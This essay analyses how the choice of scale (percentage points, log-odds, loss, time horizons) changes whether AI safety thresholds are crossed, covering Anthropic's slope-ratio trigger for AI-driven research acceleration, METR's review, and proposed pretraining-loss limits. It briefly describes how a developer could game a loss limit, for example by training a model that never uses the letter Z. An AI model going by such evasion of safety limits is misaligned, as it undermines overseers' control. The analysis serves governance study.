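Thresholds described in words can become outdated or ambiguous too. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups create them. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this covered many existing models because they make people more productive, but it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold as intended. By July, the threshold instead depended on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. In *Anthropic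 Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. Rewording a threshold can therefore change whether a model crosses it, which changing the scale can't do with a fixed score.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a numerical threshold for training computation rather than capability. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below the numerical threshold on every scale, but a report could describe it as halfway there or as one doubling away.

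| Framework | How it states the threshold | Role of test scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described capabilities, at High and Critical levels | Evidence, together with expert assessment |
| Google DeepMind | Described capability levels | Evidence, and a possible trigger for an alert |
| Anthropic | Described capabilities, and a pace of progress for AI research | Evidence, together with staff experience and judgment |
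| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above a fixed amount of training computation | One of several criteria |

None of the four sets its threshold at a particular benchmark score, which gives them some protection when tests saturate. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the tests saturate. But outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by a description rather than a score.

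Some rules in these frameworks also depend on the size of a gain. When Google DeepMind decides whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment, it considers "material increases in performance", based partly on general benchmarks. Anthropic must publish an updated risk discussion when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. If a model's score rises from 94% to 97%, one reviewer could call the three-point gain immaterial, while another could call it material because the errors halved. To apply such a rule consistently, a company would have to choose the scale and the smallest gain that counts before testing.

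## Safety triggers based on the speed of progress

A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. To apply this threshold, the company has to divide a recent rate of improvement by an earlier one. The result, the slope ratio, depends on the scale, unlike whether a score has passed a fixed bar.

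Suppose models A to D, with scores from 50% to 95.3%, came out at one-year intervals. The table shows the last year's gain divided by the first year's, for these scores and for a second series.

| Scores, one year apart | Percentage points | Log-odds | Log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.49 |
| 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Depending on the scale, the first series slows to a third of its earlier pace, stays steady, or speeds up by half. The second crosses a threshold of 2 when measured in log-odds or log error rate, but shows no acceleration in percentage points.

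A trigger that compares two slopes can give different results if the scale stretches some parts of the range more than others. The choice of zero or unit doesn't affect it, because shifting every score leaves both slopes unchanged and doubling every score doubles both. Time horizons are an extreme case of stretching. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, which by its conversion multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. At that steady pace, the horizon gains 7.6 times as many minutes each year as in the year before, so a trigger that goes off when the rate of progress doubles would go off every year if progress were measured in minutes.

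Anthropic also describes the threshold as fitting two years of progress into one. That wording has no units, but applying it still requires a scale to calculate where two years at the old pace would have led. If a score rose from 50% to 60% last year, two more years at the same pace lead to 80% in percentage points and to 77% in log-odds. A model that reaches 78% after one year has made two years of progress in log-odds but not in percentage points.

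### How Anthropic measures its pace

With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic began tracking the pace of its AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It fits the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal results, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public index.

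To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic plots AECI against time for only the Claude models that set a new high, each at its best-scoring setting. It chooses one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the period before it and another to the period after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this using each of the three models before the newest as the breakpoint.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The highest value comes from a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, where the slope jumps from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Only Mythos Preview comes after that breakpoint, so the later slope depends on one model's score and date. The date is debatable, because Anthropic's staff got an early version on February 24 but the company didn't announce the model until April 7. Those dates are 19 and 61 days after Opus 4.6 came out on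 February 5, and spreading the same gain over 19 days instead of 61 would make the slope more than three times as steep.

The score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. These refits show how much the score depends on which of the existing benchmarks are included. They can't show how harder benchmarks would change the score, and they all use the same link function, though the choice of function matters most when a model is near the ceiling on many tests.

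As two other checks, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The second check is useful because every new model might look like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic reports that the bend was there but its size varied a lot with the data and the method. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

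That choice could also explain why Anthropic's AECI and Epoch AI's public index have moved differently. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. If so, a company could get a different slope ratio for the same models by changing the mix of tasks.

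Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was close to the trend from before Mythos Preview. We would expect a one-time gain, such as one from training a much larger model, to produce a steep step followed by a return to the old trend. Later results make a one-time gain less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the system card for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

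### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

The threshold concerns acceleration that AI causes. More staff or computing power can also speed up a company's progress, so Anthropic treats the slope ratio as a first check. It reasons that if progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't be causing an acceleration. This is mostly sound, but AI could be speeding up research while something else, such as slower growth in computing power, keeps the overall pace steady. The check also works only on a scale that would show an acceleration, so percentage points near a benchmark's ceiling are unsuitable.

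Since the slope did rise, Anthropic had to explain why it didn't consider the threshold crossed. It gave four reasons:

- It traced the gains it could identify to human researchers, who said in interviews that they had no significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute.
- Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, since research also needs computing power for experiments.
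- When Anthropic followed up on early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller or of a different kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because the details are confidential. The second reason is correct, but if a company can judge a model's contribution only from later models, the measurement comes too late to serve as a warning.

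The third reason depends on how much researchers' work must speed up to double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that it would take a speedup of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower figure. Capability grows through both better methods and more training computation, so doubling the total pace through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace might now require the work to speed up about ten times.

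Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity boost of about 12 times from the newest internal models, according to Cotra. That is enough to double the speed of progress by Cotra's estimate, but less than a third of what would be needed by Anthropic's April estimate. Both rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, which are hard to verify.

### How well the method detects acceleration

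*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this kind of detection on artificial data. The researchers simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted two lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models. Unlike Anthropic, they estimated the breakpoint as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a set threshold.

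With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace was constant, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has really doubled, and the method always detects a doubling, then the chance of a real doubling after an alarm is only about 40%. The study therefore recommends using the method to decide when to investigate, not as proof that progress has accelerated. The tests also assume that capability has true,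 equal units, so they don't measure errors from the choice of scale.

### Three explanations for the 2024 break

When applied to real data, the same method found a break in April 2024. The best models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the study's detection threshold of 2, so the method would not have counted this break as a detection. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% on the ECI, and a smaller one of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024.

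Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from what succeeds. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the dates don't match exactly. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's table, came out in September, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already raised the record by about four points in May. However, the scores are uncertain by several points, so the fit could easily misplace the break by a few months.

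Another possible cause is a change in the benchmarks. The ECI's fit divides a gain in log-odds by the benchmark's slope, and according to the essay on AI's missing y-axis, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Suppose, to simplify, that only old benchmarks measured progress before the break and only new ones after it. If the new slopes were actually 2.9 times as steep, the whole acceleration would disappear. That would be a large error, but a smaller one could account for part of the break. The skills tested may also matter, because the benchmarks, according to the study, probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models are especially strong.

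A third account divides the trend by company. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 break was really a speedup at OpenAI, which then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup of about two times, but only in late 2025. Epoch AI's table allows a rough check:

| Developer | Earlier period | ECI points per year | Later period | ECI points per year |
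|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (March 2022 to May 2024) | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 to August 2025) | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2023 to June 2024) | 11.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (June 2024 to September 2025) | 12.9 |

OpenAI's pace rose sharply and Anthropic's hardly changed, which supports nostalgebraist's view. But the size of OpenAI's speedup is very uncertain. If GPT-3.5's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the speedup would fall from a factor of 3.9 to 1.6. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, which implies that Anthropic gained about 25 points a year after September 2025, almost double its earlier pace. However, that score comes from a later version of the index.

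This matters for the safety threshold because each company seems to have sped up once. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speedup to AI assistants, which were much weaker then. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's later speedup is the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress should follow a new, steeper straight line, whereas the line should keep bending upward if AI is speeding up research more and more. A year of data from a handful of models is too little to tell which is happening.

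### The doubling threshold in late 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. There, it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher value plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

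No benchmark index can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to Cotra, the version of the policy in force since July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Both conditions are easier to meet than those in the April version, read strictly. Because expected progress counts, the company can act on forecasts of future models, which answers the objection that the slope ratio measures past progress. It also takes less evidence to show that AI is a plausible cause than to demonstrate that it is the cause.

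The slope ratio also depends on the baseline. The industry-wide trend was about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a company could roughly double its ratio by comparing itself with the earlier period. Using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline prevents this.

In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same week. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates:

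| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure with all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

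METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speedup began could therefore still be right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the AECI estimate far better than METR's judgment about AI's share.

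Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The estimate is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the 95% interval extends well below and well above 2. The threshold would not count as crossed under a policy that requires the whole interval to be above 2, but it would under one that requires action whenever the interval includes 2. The second rule makes more sense because the purpose is to catch a feedback loop early, even though it will cause more false alarms. A company should choose the rule, the index, the baseline period and the method for picking breakpoints before it sees the estimate.

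### Pretraining loss as a rival scale

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no benchmarks. Before RL, developers pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

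Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's pace accelerated in 2026 when measured by loss, but in 2024 on the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 is 26 points ahead. The loss is measured before RL begins, so the later acceleration can't come from RL, and a late arrival of reasoning models can't explain everything that sped up in 2026.

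A slope ratio of 7.1 also depends on the scale. Using perplexity instead of loss would lower it by only about a tenth, because the losses cover a narrow range. A bigger problem is that part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, just as nobody knows the benchmark ceiling. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in one year and to 0.80 in the next. If the lowest possible loss is 0.75, the model removed a third of its avoidable loss in the first year and half of the rest in the second. If it is 0.50, the model removed an eighth in the first year and a seventh of the rest in the second.

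The way a developer splits text into tokens can also distort the trend. If a new method packs 5% more text into each token, the loss per token rises by about 0.045 even if the model predicts the text equally well, which would cancel two years of progress at the old pace. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If they don't, the early slope may be too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

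Pachocki's proposal avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use the slope. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Each limit is a fixed threshold, so whether a model crosses it doesn't depend on the scale.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses everything a model learns through RL. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists Kaplan's examples:

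| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Models with similar losses can have quite different AECI scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 AECI points, but their losses differ by about one month's progress at OpenAI's old pace. GPT-4.5 should be stronger than o3 judging by its lower loss, but it has a lower AECI score. Rescaling can't remove this conflict, so developers would have to decide which measure tracks the danger better.

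A limit on loss could also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that they would have a reason to put more effort into RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could also raise the loss on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would stay high enough to be permitted. The paper still supports limits on loss as one part of a larger set of rules.

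Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.88 at one company isn't comparable to 0.88 at another. A shared limit would need a shared test text that no company had trained on.

Kaplan favors combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would then need a rule for models that cross only one limit. With limits at an AECI of 145 and a loss of 0.89, for example, o3 would have crossed only the AECI limit and GPT-4.5 only the loss limit.

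## How the choice of scale shapes public views of capability jumps

Most people learn about an AI capability gain from one number in a headline or one line on a chart. Medical researchers have long tested how the way a treatment's benefit is stated affects readers. A drug that lowers the risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5% cuts the risk by half in relative terms and by five percentage points in absolute terms. An AI model's improvement from 90% to 95% accuracy can likewise be reported as half as many errors or as a gain of five points.

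### Experiments with medical risks

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. People who read the relative risk reduction thought the benefit was larger than those who read the absolute risk reduction did, by 0.41 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.79), and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81). Understanding hardly differed. The effect on persuasion is the firmer result, because the interval for perceived size almost includes zero. Health professionals and consumers reacted alike. None of the comparisons measured behavior, and none of the studies involved policymakers.

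Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, asked 2,978 people online to imagine that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily pill for $50 a month. The pill would lower their ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%. Each person saw this benefit in one of six randomly assigned formats. Of those who saw a 30% relative reduction, 74% chose the pill, compared with 51–56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats. The difference was about 20 percentage points whether people cared a lot or a little about avoiding heart disease. The participants were volunteers making an imaginary choice, and 63% had at least 17 years of education, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public.

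Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth, so a 25% reduction would help 1 patient in 100 and a 50% reduction would help 2. Many dentists who saw the relative figures thought 25 and 50 patients in 100 would benefit. Most dentists got the answer wrong in either format, though slightly more were right with absolute numbers. Readers could make the same mistake about an AI model that "halves errors". If the old model failed on 4% of tasks, the new one completes only 2 more tasks in 100.

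### Experiments with linear and logarithmic graphs

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 looks as large as one from 1,000 to 10,000. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of the same COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked whether deaths had increased more from March 31 to April 6 or from April 6 to April 12, then repeated the question with an invented infection. They also asked for a forecast one week ahead. The table gives the shares implied by their regression results.

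| Result | Linear graph | Logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer about COVID-19 deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct answer about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Forecast within the 95% range of a statistical model | 41% | 30% |
| Forecast outside the model's 99% range | 53% | 64% |

Guessing between two periods would give 50% correct answers, so a result of 10% means the logarithmic graph misled people. They probably mistook the flatter part of the curve for the smaller increase.

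Romano and colleagues also report effects on worry and policy preferences, but the evidence is much weaker. When they compared the two groups without adjustment, they found no significant difference in worry about the health crisis or in any of the four policy answers. Differences appeared only after they adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph. Since the graph affected understanding, this adjustment can itself create a difference between the groups.

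In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found that 2,500 Canadians gave nearly the same support for confinement, and expected it to last about as long, whether they saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen both kinds of graph in the news. Together, the two experiments give good evidence that the scale changes what people read from a graph, but little evidence that it changes which policies they want.

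Logarithmic graphs can also help people anticipate growth, as they did in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* at rates of around 31%. Changing the range of the vertical axis didn't affect predictions there. Forecasts in the American experiment may have been worse because deaths rose by only about 5% a day in the week people had to predict, and the curve was already flattening. A logarithmic axis is useful for extending a steady growth rate, but it can mislead someone who wants to know when the larger increase happened.

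### From health graphs to AI benchmarks

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same AI benchmark gain on different scales, so it is an inference that these effects carry over to AI. They could be stronger for AI, because readers know what a death is but may have no idea what a benchmark point means. They could be weaker if people judge AI mainly by using it.

The closest experiment varied the whole description of a model, not just the scale used for its scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six AI models after seeing a page that described it accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. The page gave a name, a release year and scores from 1 to 4, some of them based on leaderboard ranks. Before using the model, people who had seen the better description rated its intelligence at 5.46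 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the worse one. A smaller difference remained after three tasks, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the work.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the name. The paper also contradicts itself about whether people gave their initial ratings before or after seeing the page. If the ratings came first, the page can't have caused the initial difference.

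The choice of scale matters less to people who only need a ranking, because the order of two scores is the same on every scale. *More than Marketing?* (2024) found that people in research, product development and policy were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but that the scores often didn't give them enough information to make a final choice. People who read about a "huge leap" depend much more on how the writer measured it.

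### "Minimal progress" in 2022

Near-ceiling scores can make a whole field seem to have stopped improving. In the Stanford HAI interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, who helps oversee the institute's AI Index, described "minimal progress" on most of the benchmarks the index had analyzed. Parli's example was ImageNet, an image recognition test on which the best accuracy rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, from 91% in 2021.

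If the ceiling is 100%, this gain is tiny on every scale, with an error ratio of 1.01 and a log-odds gain of 0.01. It would be large only if the ceiling were barely above 91%. With a ceiling of 91.2%, for example, the new system would have removed half the avoidable errors.

Parli reasonably concluded that the field needed new benchmarks, but it would have been wrong to conclude that AI itself had nearly stopped improving. About three weeks before the interview appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which scored far higher on MMLU than GPT-3. The impression of a standstill came mostly from the choice of old benchmarks, and rescaling the ImageNet scores would not have corrected it.

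### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A scoring rule can also make gradual progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models grew, scores on some tests stayed close to chance and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the metric often creates this pattern.

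Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and counts only if all ten are correct. If four successive models get each symbol right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, independently, they get the whole answer right 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% of the time. The rate per symbol rises by ten points each time, but the rate for whole answers rises by 2.2, 7.9 and then 24.1 points. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would score zero more than half the time, so it would seem unable to do the task.

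Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many symbols were wrong, and the improvement became much smoother. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models could sometimes give the right answer. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

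Jason Wei replied that people often need an exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant, so a model can suddenly become more useful when its exact answers jump, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also reports tasks on which performance stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with a continuous metric. So the choice of metric can't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that real emergence was impossible.

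Schaeffer and others later found another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The scores depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A journalist reporting a sudden new ability should therefore check whether the test gives partial credit and whether earlier models really scored zero.

### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Anyone who expected it to repeat the 42.5-point rise on MMLU from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bound to be disappointed, because GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% and Lee puts the test's practical ceiling at about 93%. Measured in minutes of METR's time horizon, however, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was roughly 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

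How large a jump seems also depends on which earlier model people compare against. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, but OpenAI released several models stronger than GPT-4 in between. GPT-5 is 0.88 units above GPT-4o and only 0.14 above o3, which came out four months before it. Someone who had used o3 would have noticed only about an eighth of the improvement since GPT-4, and changing the scale's units would not alter that fraction.

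The study suggests using "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a unit for people who know both models, but notes that intuitions about such jumps may not be reliable. It gives no clear answer about what tasks a system two jumps ahead could do. The same expected gain can also seem larger or smaller depending on the unit. The study's forecast gain of 1.65 units over three years equals about three jumps the size of GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about two the size of GPT-4o to GPT-5.

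Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had nothing to do with measurement. On launch day, a fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the model seem weaker than it was. Many users also missed the conversational style of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from its model menu.

### A straight line and a steep curve

Epoch AI's ECI chart looks fairly straight apart from a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons rise steeply when plotted in hours. The two charts show much the same progress, but a reader who sees only one could expect either gradual improvement or an explosion, depending on the chart.

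METR's chart has had the larger public role. Nguyen and Fithian cite Steinhardt's comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped guide climate strategy. But METR's staff have warned about how people use it. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying people are "reading too much into the graph".

In May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure, caused alarm on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, too few for a stable estimate.

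The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the chart covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success. He pointed out that the version for 80% success has much lower values, though the same general shape. The lower values are a good reason not to treat the 50% horizon as the length of work a model does reliably, but they aren't evidence of slower growth, because a curve can be much lower and still double at the same rate.

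Marcus also asked for results at 95% or 99% success. METR had estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire suite contained. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the total.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steep curve on a linear one. One reader had this backwards, commenting under the article that the logarithmic scale had created the alarming curve and that a linear axis would show steady gains.

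### How the Mythos Preview jump became months of progress

Anthropic described the jump to Mythos Preview as a change of slope on its own capability index, the AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* expressed the same jump in months of progress, using scores read off Anthropic's chart of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would take about six months, but Anthropic announced the two models two months apart.

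The title's "over eight months" comes from a different calculation. Anthropic's highest slope ratio was 4.28, and two months at 4.28 times the usual pace is about 8.6 months of progress. The author noticed that the two results disagree and suggested the scores read off the chart might be wrong.

The article then converted the months into hours of human work. If time horizons normally double every three months, 8.6 months is almost three doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours to 87 hours. Using six months instead would give 48 hours. The article also considered a horizon that then doubled every month, which would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026.

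The author called that scenario unlikely and the numbers extremely uncertain, but people can easily drop such caveats when they repeat a striking figure. In November, METR's new tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about one work week long. METR had warned in January against speculating about horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, but most human tasks that take months involve working with others.

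Other observers measured the same jump against other trends. The table gives the results in months ahead of trend. For Anthropic's index, the conversion assumes that Opus 4.6 was on trend.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Public ECI, as estimated by outsiders | about 0 |
| Anthropic's index, from scores read off the chart | about 4 |
| Anthropic's index, from the highest slope ratio | about 6.6 |
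| Cyber ECI | about 7 |

The estimate of zero comes from Todd, and the cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI. Both can be right because a model can be far ahead of the trend in cybersecurity but close to it in general. Part of the disagreement is about whose trend to use. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's scale and found a break in the trend for Anthropic's models but not in the trend across companies. By this account, Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

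Months are easier to understand than index points, but the conversion from points to months depends on the choice of index, baseline and dates. An article that describes a gain only as "eight months in two" leaves out all three.

### Three announcements of similar gains

Companies also choose different scales when they announce new models. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-5 that when the model reasoned before responding, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The error rates were 4.8% for GPT-5 and 22% for o3. Anthropic's 2026 reports on Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 gave plain scores for CyberGym and FrontierCode 2.0. All three gains are 16 or 17 points.

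| Model and test | Old and new scores | Percentage-point gain | Reduction in failures | Increase in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answers without a factual error | 78% → 95.2% | 17.2 | 78% | 22% |
| Mythos Preview, CyberGym | 67% → 83% | 16 | 48% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% → 49.1% | 16.7 | 25% | 52% |

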